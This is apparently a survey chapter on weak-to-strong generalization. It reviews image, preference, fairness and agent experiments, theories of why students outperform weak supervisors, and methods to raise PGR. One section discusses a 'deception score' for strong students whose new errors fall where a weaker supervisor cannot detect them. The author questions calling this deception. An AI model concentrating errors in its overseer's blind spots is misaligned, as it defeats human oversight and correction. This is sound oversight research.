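The weak-to-strong design needs little change for image classification, because every test picture has a known label. For preferences, safety properties and tasks with many steps, researchers have had to change what the supervisor provides, what counts as the ceiling, or how they score the student.

### AlexNet as the supervisor

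Burns and colleagues reported an image experiment in an appendix to their 2023 paper. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 classifier that picks the correct category out of ImageNet's 1,000 for 56.6% of pictures. The students were two DINO models, which had learned from unlabeled pictures. The researchers trained only a simple classifier on each model's internal features, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 pictures, and tested it on another 10,000. The ceiling was the same kind of classifier trained on correct labels.

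| Student | Supervisor | Student's score | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The ResNet student gained 4.1 of a possible 7.1 points, a PGR of about 58%. The ViT student gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of about 42%. The ViT gained nearly twice as much accuracy but has the lower PGR because its ceiling is 11.2 points higher. It would have needed 67.2% accuracy to match the ResNet's PGR. The ViT is the better classifier, but PGR measures how much of a model's ability the weak labels brought out. By that measure the ViT did worse, finishing 10.7 points below its ceiling, compared with 3.0 for the ResNet.

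The DINO models were pretrained without classification labels, so the result can't come from answers in their pretraining data, as it might on the language tasks.

### Students that also see correct labels

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, applied the design to more image datasets and modified the confidence loss. In the 2023 version, the researcher fixes how much weight the student's own answer gets. Guo and colleagues wanted the weight to vary by image, so that when the student was confident, its answer could outweigh the supervisor's.

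The formula they print seems to do the opposite. If *p* is the student's probability for its own preferred answer and *q* is its probability for the supervisor's answer, the formula simplifies to

weight on the student's own answer = *q* ÷ (*p* + *q*)

When the student and supervisor agree, the weight on the student's answer is one half. If the student gives "cat" 90% and the supervisor's answer, "dog", only 5%, the weight on "cat" drops to about 5%, and training pulls the student towards "dog". The mistake may be only in the printed formula, but a team that worked from the paper instead of the code would build something different from what the text describes.

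According to the abstract, students surpassed strong models trained on whole datasets, but those students learned from the correct labels as well as the supervisor's. On ImageNet, a ViT scored 83.5% after training on correct labels alone and 83.9% after training on both. A weak model's labels can evidently add a little to correct ones, but that doesn't help an overseer who has no correct labels.

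Some of the experiments used only the supervisor's labels. The PGRs below are calculated from the published accuracies on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. In plain distillation, the student learns to match the supervisor's probabilities.

| Supervisor and student | Gap to ceiling | Plain distillation | 2023 confidence loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet-V1, WRN-40-2 | 4.8 points | 84% | 83% | 89% |
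| ShuffleNet-V2, ResNet32×4 | 5.5 | 70% | 80% | 84% |
| ShuffleNet-V1, ResNet32×4 | 7.5 | 74% | 78% | 81% |
| MobileNet-V2, VGG13 | 8.4 | 63% | 67% | 72% |
| MobileNet-V2, ResNet50 | 13.6 | 48% | 56% | 58% |

The new loss performed best every time, but it beat the 2023 loss by less than half a percentage point of accuracy. PGR mostly fell as the gap widened, as it had with the two DINO students.

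These PGRs are probably too high. Guo and colleagues don't mention dividing the training pictures between supervisor and student. If the supervisor had already been trained on the correct labels for the pictures it labelled, the labels it produced were more accurate than its test score suggests.

The CIFAR-100 students also had no pretraining, so the weak labels can't have drawn out existing knowledge. Their advantage must have another source, such as a better architecture. Language models seem to be different. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of checkpoints (copies of a model saved during pretraining) and found that students surpassed their supervisors only after enough pretraining. They accept that the effect can arise without pretraining in some settings. The CIFAR-100 results are therefore weak evidence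 about drawing out knowledge from pretraining, which the original experiment was designed to study. Guo and colleagues' pretrained ViT is a closer match to that experiment. Trained only on labels from a supervisor that scored 80.4%, it scored 82.5% on ImageNet against a ceiling of 83.5%, a PGR of 68%.

### CLIP and the missing baseline

Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, used CLIP as the student. CLIP had already learned a lot about the task from pictures paired with text, so it could score how well a picture matches the words "a photo of a dog". The supervisor was an ordinary image classifier, and the ceiling was CLIP tuned on correct labels. The pictures for the experiment came from DomainNet, which shows 345 kinds of object in six styles.

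The researchers found that the usual ways of tuning CLIP on weak labels left its accuracy close to its supervisor's. Their method represents each category by a prototype, which is a point in CLIP's internal space. Each prototype starts at CLIP's encoding of "a photo of a" followed by the category's name, and training then moves the prototypes to fit the supervisor's probabilities. The model assigns a new picture to the category with the closest prototype.

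| Style | Supervisor | Plain distillation | Prototypes | Ceiling | PGR with prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infographics | 31.7% | 35.8% | 46.1% | 50.8% | 75% |
| Sketches | 52.3% | 59.9% | 64.0% | 66.6% | 82% |
| Clip art | 67.2% | 70.7% | 73.1% | 74.3% | 84% |
| Paintings | 67.9% | 68.3% | 71.8% | 72.2% | 90% |
| Quick doodles | 46.7% | 48.2% | 48.0% | 49.9% | 39% |
| Photographs | 85.1% | 83.7% | 85.4% | 85.3% | 129% |

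The figure for photographs is meaningless, since the supervisor was only 0.24 points below the ceiling. The others look excellent, but on clip art the supervisor's accuracy seems to have made little difference. Li and colleagues tried five other supervisors there, with accuracies from 51.3% to 69.5%, and the students all scored between 71.8% and 72.5%. A supervisor 18 points better improved the student by about half a point.

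The most likely explanation is that CLIP could already do most of the task and the prototypes preserved that ability. The result on doodles is consistent with this. The researchers note that CLIP recognizes doodles poorly without training, and on them the prototypes did no better than plain distillation. The zero-shot baseline would settle the question, but the results tables omit it. PGR can't settle it because it measures improvement over the supervisor, not over zero-shot CLIP. PGR was 90% with the least accurate of the five supervisors and 62.5% with the most accurate, though the two students performed almost equally well.

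The study also compared both confidence losses with plain distillation, and the ranking depended on the image collection. With a simple classifier on CLIP's features, plain distillation averaged 61.1% on DomainNet, Guo and colleagues' loss 60.7% and the 2023 loss 54.0%. On infographics, the student trained with the 2023 loss scored 18.4%, 13 points below its supervisor. On another collection, OfficeHome, plain distillation came last with 69.0%, behind the 2023 loss at 70.2% and Guo and colleagues' loss at 71.5%.

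### Harmlessness with a conflicting goal

*Super(ficial)-alignment* applies the design to reward models that judge which of two responses is less harmful. A GPT-2 supervisor trained on 4,000 correct comparisons labels another 4,000 for a larger student. The ceiling is the larger model trained on the correct comparisons. Students beat their supervisors in most cases, which is more encouraging than the PGR of roughly 10% on ChatGPT preferences in 2023.

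The paper's main interest is what happens when the student has a second goal that conflicts with harmlessness. In one version, training actively rewards the student for harmful judgements whenever it leans that way. In a more realistic version, the student also trains on 4,000 correctly labelled examples of helpfulness. Conflicting goals usually cost some accuracy, and the researchers wanted to know whether the new errors fall where the supervisor could notice them. They measured this with a deception score:

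1. Train a student on the weak harmlessness labels alone.
2. Train another copy with the conflicting goal added.
3. Collect the test comparisons that only the copy without the conflict gets right.
4. Find the share of these on which the ceiling model gives the correct answer at least 75% probability and the supervisor gives it less.

If the conflict causes 200 new errors, and 60 of them are on comparisons classed as known to the ceiling model but unknown to the supervisor, the deception score is 0.3.

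The scores for reward models were all around or above 0.2, and some exceeded 0.5, especially with the smallest GPT-2 as supervisor. Scores were higher with more capable students and lower with more capable supervisors. This pattern held at other confidence thresholds between 70% and 85%, though each result comes from a single run. The researchers suggest that a strong student can identify what its supervisor doesn't know and gives up accuracy there first.

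A mechanism that involves no deception would produce the same figures. The student learns from the supervisor's probabilities. The supervisor may have assigned the right answer a probability of 95% on topics it knows and 55% on topics it doesn't. If a conflicting goal lowers the student's confidence in the right answer by ten percentage points on every topic, 95% becomes 85% and the student still answers correctly, but 55% becomes 45% and it answers incorrectly. The new errors are then concentrated where the supervisor was unsure, even though the student doesn't model what the supervisor knows.

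The researchers checked one explanation other than deception. A stronger student has a larger region of knowledge that its supervisor lacks, so even randomly placed errors would fall in that region more often. With the largest GPT-2 as supervisor, the deception score grew faster than the region did, so the region's size can't account for the whole increase. But the check doesn't address uneven supervision, which would also push the score above chance. The researchers concede a similar ambiguity in their results without a conflicting goal, where wrong weak labels could explain the errors.

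They also tried training only on examples that the supervisor had labelled correctly and confidently, which didn't help. This is some evidence against the idea that students simply learn which labels are unreliable. It doesn't rule out the innocent mechanism, because the student then gets almost no guidance on topics the supervisor doesn't know, so little counteracts the conflicting goal there. Placing an intermediate model between supervisor and student lowered the scores, but not enough to solve the problem.

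"Deception" is therefore too strong a word for what the experiment measured. The result is still a problem for oversight, because a supervisor can't correct errors it doesn't detect, whether or not they are deliberate.

### Training the assistant on preferences

*Super(ficial)-alignment* also repeats the experiment with preference optimisation, which trains the assistant directly on pairs of better and worse responses instead of building a separate reward model. The supervisor's labels mark only the preferred response, without a probability. The deception scores follow the same pattern, including with Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

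The ordinary weak-to-strong effect was less reliable. With SimPO, the main training method, students of the two smallest GPT-2 models did worse than their supervisors, and students of better supervisors didn't gain consistently. So changing the training method made the gains unreliable, even on the same harmlessness data.

*Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024) does away with the supervisor's labels. The researchers align a small model to human preferences, then compare its behaviour before and after:

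reward for a response = β × log(probability after alignment ÷ probability before)

Suppose alignment raises the small model's probability of writing one response from 1% to 4% and lowers its probability of writing another from 8% to 4%. The two responses are now equally likely, but the reward is positive for the one that became more likely and negative for the other. The strong model trains on these rewards, with a limit on how far it may move from its original behaviour. It learns from how alignment changed the small model's probabilities, so it needn't copy the small model's writing. But if alignment taught the small model a bad habit, the strong model would learn that from the rewards too.

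### Fairness, robustness and privacy

A student could become more accurate than its supervisor and still lose other qualities the supervisor had. Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generalizing Trust* with Pythia language models of different sizes, looking at fairness, resistance to deliberately altered inputs, performance on text in an unfamiliar style, and privacy.

Each property needed its own training method and dataset. The fairness experiments used records about adults, and the goal was for the model to say "yes" equally often to people in two groups, defined for example by race or gender. A penalty during training discouraged answers that varied with group membership. The privacy experiments used emails from the company Enron and added noise during training so that the finished model would be nearly the same if any one record were missing.

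They then compared giving special training to neither model, to the supervisor only, and to both models. Fairness and both kinds of robustness improved significantly when both models had the training, but there was no sign of weak-to-strong transfer for privacy.

The three arrangements leave out a fourth, in which only the student gets the special training. Without it, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the supervisor, because the student was also trained directly for the property. This matters less in practice for fairness, because an overseer could apply the fairness penalty without knowing any correct answers. The penalty uses only the model's answers and people's group membership.

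The failure on privacy probably occurred because privacy depends on how a model treats its own training data. Labels can show a larger student what a fair decision looks like, but they can't stop it from memorizing the new examples it trains on, even if the supervisor memorized nothing.

### Agents that learn from another model's attempts

Agents take a series of actions, so there is no single answer to label. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) had the weak agent supply trajectories, complete records of its attempts at a task. They used three simulated environments: WebShop, where the agent looks for a product that fits a request; ScienceWorld, where it runs simple experiments; and AlfWorld, where it does household chores.

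The weak agent, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, learned from expert demonstrations and then attempted each training task several times. The researchers merged its attempts into a tree, in which attempts share a path until their actions differ. Suppose the agent tries twice to buy a concealer for sensitive skin. It makes the same search both times, but opens a product for sensitive skin in one attempt and ignores that requirement in the other. The tree branches where the agent chooses a product, which identifies that choice as the one that mattered.

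The researchers trained the strong agent in two ways. One used pairs of branches that lead to better and worse results. The other used a search algorithm to find the most promising path through the tree, which the strong agent then imitated. The scores are average rewards out of 100:

| Agent | WebShop | ScienceWorld | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent (7B) | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| Strong agent (13B), expert demonstrations only | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
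| Strong agent, then its own attempts | 52.0 | 54.9 | 53.7 |
| Student, pairs of branches | 53.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Student, best paths | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| Ceiling | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |

In all three environments, students trained on the best paths beat the strong agent that had learned only from experts. The gain also appeared with newer Llama and Qwen models. Organizing the attempts helped. For Llama 3 8B on AlfWorld, random pairs of attempts raised the reward from 59.7 to 60.4, pairs from the tree to 61.9, and best paths to 65.7. More attempts helped at first, but performance on AlfWorld began to fall beyond seven.

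This is less clearly weak supervision, because the environment scored every attempt and so the training signal included which attempts worked. The weak agent supplied attempts but didn't judge them. A person overseeing an agent on a task they can't evaluate has no such scorer. The method may still be an efficient way to train agents wherever success is easy to check. The strong agent in the table learned from ordinary pairs, so a fairer test of the weak agent's contribution would build the same kind of tree from the strong agent's own attempts.

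The paper is also unclear about what training the students had already received. It argues that uninformative attempts would leave a student no worse than the strong agent trained on expert demonstrations, which suggests that the students had already been trained on those demonstrations. If so, the fair baseline on WebShop is that strong agent's 51.0, not the weak agent's 47.1.

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents trained by reinforcement learning generalize well to other tasks in the same environment, and that moving from easy to hard tasks during training improves them further. It studies generalization across tasks and environments, not supervision by a weaker model. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) notes that agents trained on recorded trajectories often break when the interface changes slightly, and asks whether standard benchmarks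 can separate understanding the task from learning the interface. Ye and colleagues tested some of their agents on unseen tasks, but within the same environments, so the gains could come partly from understanding the tasks and partly from learning the interface.

### What recurs and what can't be compared

Students surpassed their supervisors in every domain measured by accuracy or reward, except with certain methods, such as SimPO with small supervisors or the 2023 confidence loss on infographics.

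Wider gaps between supervisor and student led to worse results in more than one domain. PGR was lower for the DINO student with the higher ceiling, and it fell from 84% to 48% with plain distillation on CIFAR-100. This pattern resembles the chess results more than the language results, where PGR rose with the student's size. On harmlessness, when the gap was wider, a larger share of the errors occurred where the supervisor couldn't catch them.

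The sizes of the gains are much harder to compare, because the studies changed the reference points.

| Study | What the supervisor supplies | Upper reference point | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, images | Labels | Same features, correct labels | Accuracy and PGR |
| Guo and colleagues | Labels, often alongside correct ones | Student trained on correct labels | Accuracy |
| Li and colleagues | Probabilities for each category | CLIP tuned on correct labels | Accuracy |
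| *Super(ficial)-alignment* | Preferences between responses | For deception, a student without the conflicting goal | Accuracy and deception score |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Labels from a model trained for fairness, robustness or privacy | Strong model trained directly | A separate measure for each property |
| Ye and colleagues | Attempts scored by the environment | Strong agent trained to prefer expert attempts to its own | Average reward and success rate |

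In the agent results, PGR depends heavily on the choice of ceiling. On WebShop, the student trained on best paths has a PGR of 88% with the paper's ceiling. The original design would use the strong agent trained on expert demonstrations as the ceiling, which would make PGR 251%. Whether the student reached the paper's ceiling also depends on the metric. Its average reward was lower than the ceiling's (56.9 vs. 58.3), but its success rate was higher (99.0% vs. 96.5%).

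## Why a student can outperform its teacher

A theory of why a student outperforms its supervisor has to explain why the student learns the supervisor's mistakes less well than its correct answers.

### Which mistakes a student copies

In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Burns and colleagues compared supervisors that were equally accurate but made different mistakes. They used linear probing on the SciQ science questions, so the student was a simple classifier that could use all of a mid-sized model's internal features. They trained it on three kinds of labels:

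- **Easy to imitate.** The labels came from a classifier that used only some of the same features, so the student could reproduce them. The student barely improved on its supervisor, and agreed with it far more often than the supervisor was right.
- **Random.** The researchers took the correct labels and flipped enough of them at random to match the first supervisor's accuracy. The student did much better than its labels.
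- **Mixed.** The researchers added random flips to the labels of a classifier that used 300 features. The student recovered roughly that classifier's accuracy, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

A student can avoid learning its teacher's random errors because nothing in a question predicts them. Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong at random. A student that can't tell which ones are wrong does best in training by giving the right answer a probability of 70% on every question. If it then picks the more likely answer, it is always right. But if all the wrong labels are on the longest questions, the student can learn to answer long questions wrongly.

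Burns and colleagues made six sets of labels for each of several language datasets, all with the same error rate but with different mistakes. One set had the weak supervisor's own mistakes and another had random ones. In the other four, the mistakes fell on the longest questions, the shortest questions, those the strong ceiling was least sure of, or those it answered correctly with the most confidence. PGR varied widely between the sets. Students overfitted much faster when the mistakes were on the longest questions than when they were the weak supervisor's own.

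In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to each question that gave the supervisor's answer and asked the student for its own. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although the loss still helped on several tasks. This matters for oversight because superhuman models may be able to imitate people very easily.

### Wrong labels with correctly labelled neighbours

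Real supervisors don't make random mistakes. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain how a student can still avoid copying them. Their example is a crude rule for sorting film reviews, which labels a review positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. Here is how the rule would treat three invented reviews, all of them positive:

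| Review | Label from the rule |
|---|---|
| The acting is incredible. | Positive |
| The acting is anything but horrible. | Negative |
| The acting is superb. | None |

A student that represents meaning well tends to give all three reviews the same answer, so it can match the wrong label on the second only by getting the first wrong. If reviews like these have more right labels than wrong ones, the student fits the labels best by calling them all positive. This corrects the label on the second review and also gets the third right, though the rule did not label it. Lang and colleagues call the first effect pseudolabel correction and the second coverage expansion.

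Neither effect is automatic. A student that only counts words can put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It then reproduces the rule perfectly but learns nothing about words like "superb".

The theory requires that wrongly labelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases, and that the student usually treats neighbours alike. In the simplest case, where it always does, and under some further conditions,

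student's error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α × (1 − 1.5*c*)

Here α is the share of labels that are wrong, and *c* measures how well the correctly and wrongly labelled examples are connected. If *c* is zero, the limit is the sum of the two kinds of error. If *c* is above two-thirds, the second term is negative, and the student's error must be smaller than its disagreement with the labels.

Lang and colleagues tested the film-review rule on real reviews. Their student was a simple classifier on top of a pretrained language model. The student's errors below are the worst of five runs, and the limit comes from a tighter version of the formula.

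| True sentiment | Wrong labels from the rule | Student's error on labelled reviews | Theoretical limit | Student's error on unlabelled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 5% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 37% | 29% |

The student did much better than guessing on reviews without a label. It corrected the rule on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the rule on positive ones. The theory fits both results, since only the limit for negative reviews is below the rule's own error rate. However, the researchers needed the true labels to calculate the limits, and they could only estimate *c* because computing it exactly is impractical.

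### Measuring the gain by the disagreement

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) gives a formula for how much the student improves on its supervisor. For example, two identical houses are each worth 100, and the supervisor values them at 103 and 101. The student can't tell the houses apart, so it must give both the same price, and the price that best fits the supervisor's valuations is 102. The supervisor's average squared error is (9 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5, and the student's is 4. The average squared difference between their valuations is 1, which equals the student's improvement.

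The general result assumes that the functions the student can learn include the truth and form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. Let *f* be the truth, *w* the supervisor, and D the average squared difference between two functions over all inputs. The student *s* is the function in the set with the smallest D(*s*, *w*).

1. Move the student a small fraction *t* of the way towards the truth. The result is still in the set, so it can't be closer to the supervisor than the student already was: D(*s* + *t*(*f* − *s*), *w*) ≥ D(*s*, *w*).
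2. Expand the square, subtract D(*s*, *w*) from both sides and divide by *t*. This leaves 2E[(*s* − *w*)(*f* − *s*)] + *t*D(*s*, *f*) ≥ 0.
3. As *t* shrinks to zero, the second term vanishes, so E[(*s* − *w*)(*f* − *s*)] ≥ 0.
4. The supervisor's error is D(*w*, *f*) = D(*s*, *w*) + D(*s*, *f*) + 2E[(*s* − *w*)(*f* − *s*)]. The last term can't be negative, so

D(*s*, *f*) ≤ D(*w*, *f*) − D(*s*, *w*)

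The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the disagreement between the two, which Charikar and colleagues call the misfit. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18.

The proof also assumes squared error, unlimited weak labels and a student that fits those labels as well as possible. Convexity holds if only the model's last, linear layer is trained, but generally not if the whole network is. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for limited data and a true function that the student can closely approximate but not match, but its error terms can be large. One is a multiple of the square root of the best possible student's error. If that error is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, and the term could cancel most of a gain of 0.12. Another term shrinks so slowly that halving it takes sixteen times as many labels.

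In tests on artificial data, the improvement almost equalled the misfit. The researchers also had each of eight small models supervise a larger one in predicting a property of molecules. The student with the lowest value of supervisor's error minus misfit was the best, but every student's actual error was 0.04 to 0.17 higher than this value, so the error terms mattered. Choosing a student this way requires knowing the supervisor's true error, and anyone with the correct labels to measure that could just score the students.

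Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to a broad family of error measures that includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. If the student's set isn't convex, Mulgund and Pabbaraju blend several strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks to zero as the number of models grows. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for another measure of error, with an added assumption about the models' confidence.

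### When disagreement means the student is worse

This result depends on the assumption that the student can represent the truth. Suppose the two houses in the example really are worth 103 and 101, because one has a garden the student can't see. The supervisor is now exactly right and the student's price of 102 is worse, even though their disagreement is still 1. Charikar and colleagues found the same reversal when they swapped their weak and strong models, and the disagreement then matched the accuracy the student lost.

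For students that fit a linear model, Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, replace the inequality with an exact equation:

gain = supervisor's error that the student can't represent − student's error with perfect labels

They also construct two situations in which the inputs, the supervisor's labels and the trained student are identical and only the truth differs. The student's squared error is higher than the supervisor's in one situation (4.25 against 3.25) and lower in the other (8.25 against 11.25). Burns and colleagues had asked whether researchers could estimate a student's error without any labels. This example shows that they can't, however much unlabelled data they have, unless they also assume something about the truth.

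The equation also helps explain why equally accurate supervisors produced such different students. In another of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in both cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest mistakes.

The 2025 paper by Yao and colleagues limits both the possible gain and the possible loss in classification:

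supervisor's error − C√*d* ≤ student's error ≤ supervisor's error + C√*d*

Here *d* is the disagreement that remains after training, and C is a constant. Training makes *d* small, which leaves the student less room to improve, but the bounds alone are little help in predicting which model will be better. They mostly show that two models with similar predictions have similar errors.

The paper also covers calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For yes-or-no questions, the student's calibration error can differ from its supervisor's by at most √(1 − e^(−*d*)). If *d* is 0.05, the limit is 0.22, so if a supervisor is off by 5 percentage points on average, its student could be off by as much as 27. In tests with GPT-2 and Pythia models on harmlessness preferences, better supervisors produced more accurate students, but larger students tended to be worse calibrated.

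### Whether different models teach each other more

The misfit can be measured only after the student has been trained. Goel and colleagues looked for something that predicts the gain beforehand. They measured how similar the supervisor was to the untrained student, allowing for the fact that accurate models agree often by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

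Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer.

Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, students gained more when they were less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this relationship came from differences in accuracy, because a student that starts out near chance has little in common with its supervisor and a lot to gain. Controlling for the accuracy gap weakened the correlation to −0.35, so similarity was still useful for predicting gains but accounted for only about 12% of the remaining variation.

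Goel and colleagues also tested whether the student relies only on its existing knowledge or also learns from the supervisor. They compared the student with a copy of the strong model trained on correct labels. When the supervisor was wrong and this copy was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time, which they attribute to elicitation. When the supervisor was right and the copy was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, which they attribute to knowledge from the supervisor.

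The second inference is less secure, because another copy trained on the correct labels with a different random seed would probably also get some of the first copy's mistakes right. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the 42.2% came from the supervisor. If supervisors do pass on knowledge, the usual strong ceiling isn't a true upper limit. Weakly supervised students gained 7.4 points of accuracy over the untrained student, compared with 11.2 for training on correct labels. A perfect combination of the supervisor's and the strong model's knowledge would have gained 14.1.

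In a study of 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. This is worrying because, if the trend continues, models may have less to learn from one another. But the study establishes only correlations, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing how capable it is.

### What pretraining contributes

All these accounts depend on how the student represents the problem, and language models get their representations from pretraining. Burns and colleagues found direct evidence that weak labels can improve a representation, apparently by making the right answers easier to read off the model's internal activity. A linear probe trained with correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on some of the language tasks. When they first fine-tuned the strong model on weak labels, the probe reached 78%. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels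 gave 82%.

In their 2026 paper on pretraining, Yao and colleagues explain mathematically why a student needs a good starting point to outperform its teacher. In their simplified model, the right answer depends on a single direction in a space with very many dimensions. A student that starts in a random direction is almost at right angles to the correct one, and noise overwhelms the little guidance it gets, so it fails even with correct labels. Pretraining, which they represent as finding the direction in which the data vary most, can start the student close enough to the correct direction for weak labels to move it closer. The student then improves until the supervisor's bias stops it.

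The proof requires the student to start within a small angle, which ranges from 0.6 to 6.1 degrees across its three worked examples. In simulations, students could start up to about 50 degrees away.

The team's experiments with 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, on harmlessness and helpfulness preferences, match this theory. Students from roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints failed to beat their supervisor, and gains levelled off at later checkpoints. But almost any theory would predict that a barely trained model does badly.

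In one setting, the accuracy of a linear probe on each checkpoint accounted for about 90% of the variation in student performance. The students were themselves linear classifiers on top of a frozen model, which makes this result less surprising.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyses a student that has to find the relevant feature itself. Pretraining has narrowed the search to a small group of dimensions, but not to the exact direction within that group. The student generates inputs almost entirely within the group, and the weak model scores them. The number of examples the student needs therefore depends on the size of the group, not the whole space. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it grows as the group's size to the power of 1.5, so if 100 of 10,000 dimensions matter, the figure is 100^1.5, or 1,000.

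They also prove that the student keeps what it knew about other tasks, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can make it forget tasks that use similar features. But the ordinary fine-tuning in this comparison also draws its inputs from the whole space, so the advantage may come from the choice of inputs rather than from weak supervision. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the student's error on the target feature is smaller than the weak model's. It explains how a student could learn the task efficiently without losing other abilities, but not how it could outperform its teacher at that task.

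In some settings, a student can outperform its teacher without pretraining. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that this can happen even if both are the same kind of linear model, with the same features and training rule. In some cases, it happens only when the number of weak labels is in a middle range. With too few labels, the student doesn't learn enough, and with too many, it can reproduce the teacher's noise. They note that a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues also found that adding labels from a weaker model eventually eliminates the gain.

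Stopping training early can have a similar effect. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), a student that stops early learns the parts of the supervisor's function that are no more complex than the target, but little of the rest.

### How far the explanations agree

In most of these theories, a student improves on its supervisor when something stops it from copying the supervisor's mistakes but lets it learn the rest. That something may be the student's representation of the problem, a shortage of labels or an early end to training, and several of these could operate at once in a real language model. In Goel and colleagues' account, the supervisor also contributes knowledge of its own, but the evidence for this is weaker.

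Whether to collect more weak labels depends on why the student doesn't copy its supervisor's mistakes. More labels help if the student can't represent those mistakes, but eventually hurt if it just hasn't seen enough labels to learn them. Researchers can test which explanation is right by varying the number of labels.

The theories have little record of predicting new results. Charikar and colleagues' formula and Lang and colleagues' limits fit their experiments quite well, but both calculations used the correct labels. According to Li and Cai, *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* provides measures that predict trends without labels, though only under particular assumptions about representations. Goel and colleagues' similarity measure is also available before training, but the runs they report are the same ones in which they found the correlation. The failure of early checkpoints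 is the clearest case of a theory agreeing with a new language-model experiment, but it was easy to predict. Awano and Suzuki tested their theory only on synthetic data, and an exact formula for the middle range of label counts exists only for linear and random-feature models.

This work has not yet explained why plain fine-tuning recovered so much more of the gap on OpenAI's language tasks than on its reward-modelling task. The error-structure experiments suggest that mistakes about human preferences may be easier to imitate. Researchers could test this by replacing the teacher's errors with the same number of random label flips and seeing whether PGR rises. If it stayed near 10%, the problem would more likely lie in how the student represents preferences, which would fit the improvement Burns and colleagues got from generative fine-tuning.

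## Attempts to raise the score, by hand and by automated search

Plain fine-tuning usually leaves the student well short of the ceiling, so many groups have looked for ways to raise PGR. Some methods change the loss function. Most of the others try to improve the labels by combining several supervisors, letting the strong model help its supervisor, or discarding the labels most likely to be wrong. EleutherAI's attempts mostly failed, but other groups have reported large gains. Shi and colleagues got PGRs of up to 100% on mathematics with some models. In April 2026, a team of AI agents searched for methods and reached a PGR of 97% on a task where two researchers had reached 23%.

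### Several supervisors instead of one

The simplest idea is to have several weak supervisors vote. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained copies of a small GPT-2 model on different random samples of the SciQ science questions and combined their answers. Each cell in the table below gives accuracy with a single supervisor, then with the combined supervisors.

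| Supervisors | Supervisor | GPT-2 Large as student | GPT-2 XL as student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 copies of GPT-2 Small | 66.1% → 68.9% | 67.6% → 68.8% | 68.2% → 68.2% |
| 7 copies of GPT-2 Medium | 69.4% → 71.4% | 71.7% → 72.7% | 73.0% → 73.8% |

Voting improved the labels every time, but larger students gained less from it. With the smallest supervisors, GPT-2 XL gained nothing and ended up slightly worse than they were. Voting also creates a problem for PGR because the result depends on which supervisor is the baseline. If it is the improved supervisor, GPT-2 XL's PGR turns negative although its accuracy hasn't changed. If it is the original supervisor, PGR counts any improvement in the labels as generalization by the student.

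Sang and colleagues also tried boosting, in which each new supervisor focuses on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. In one version, the third supervisor was right only 52% of the time, close to guessing, and GPT-2 XL became less accurate. *EnsemW2S* (2025) combines supervisors one token at a time, which suits written answers better than a single vote on each question.

Voting works badly when only one supervisor knows the answer. Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, therefore gave each supervisor a specialty. They used up to eight AlexNet classifiers, each responsible for 125 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, to supervise a newer DINO model. Since nobody tells the student which specialist to believe, the method uses the student's own guesses:

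1. Train the student on labels from one general supervisor.
2. For each picture, pick the specialist whose answer is closest to the student's.
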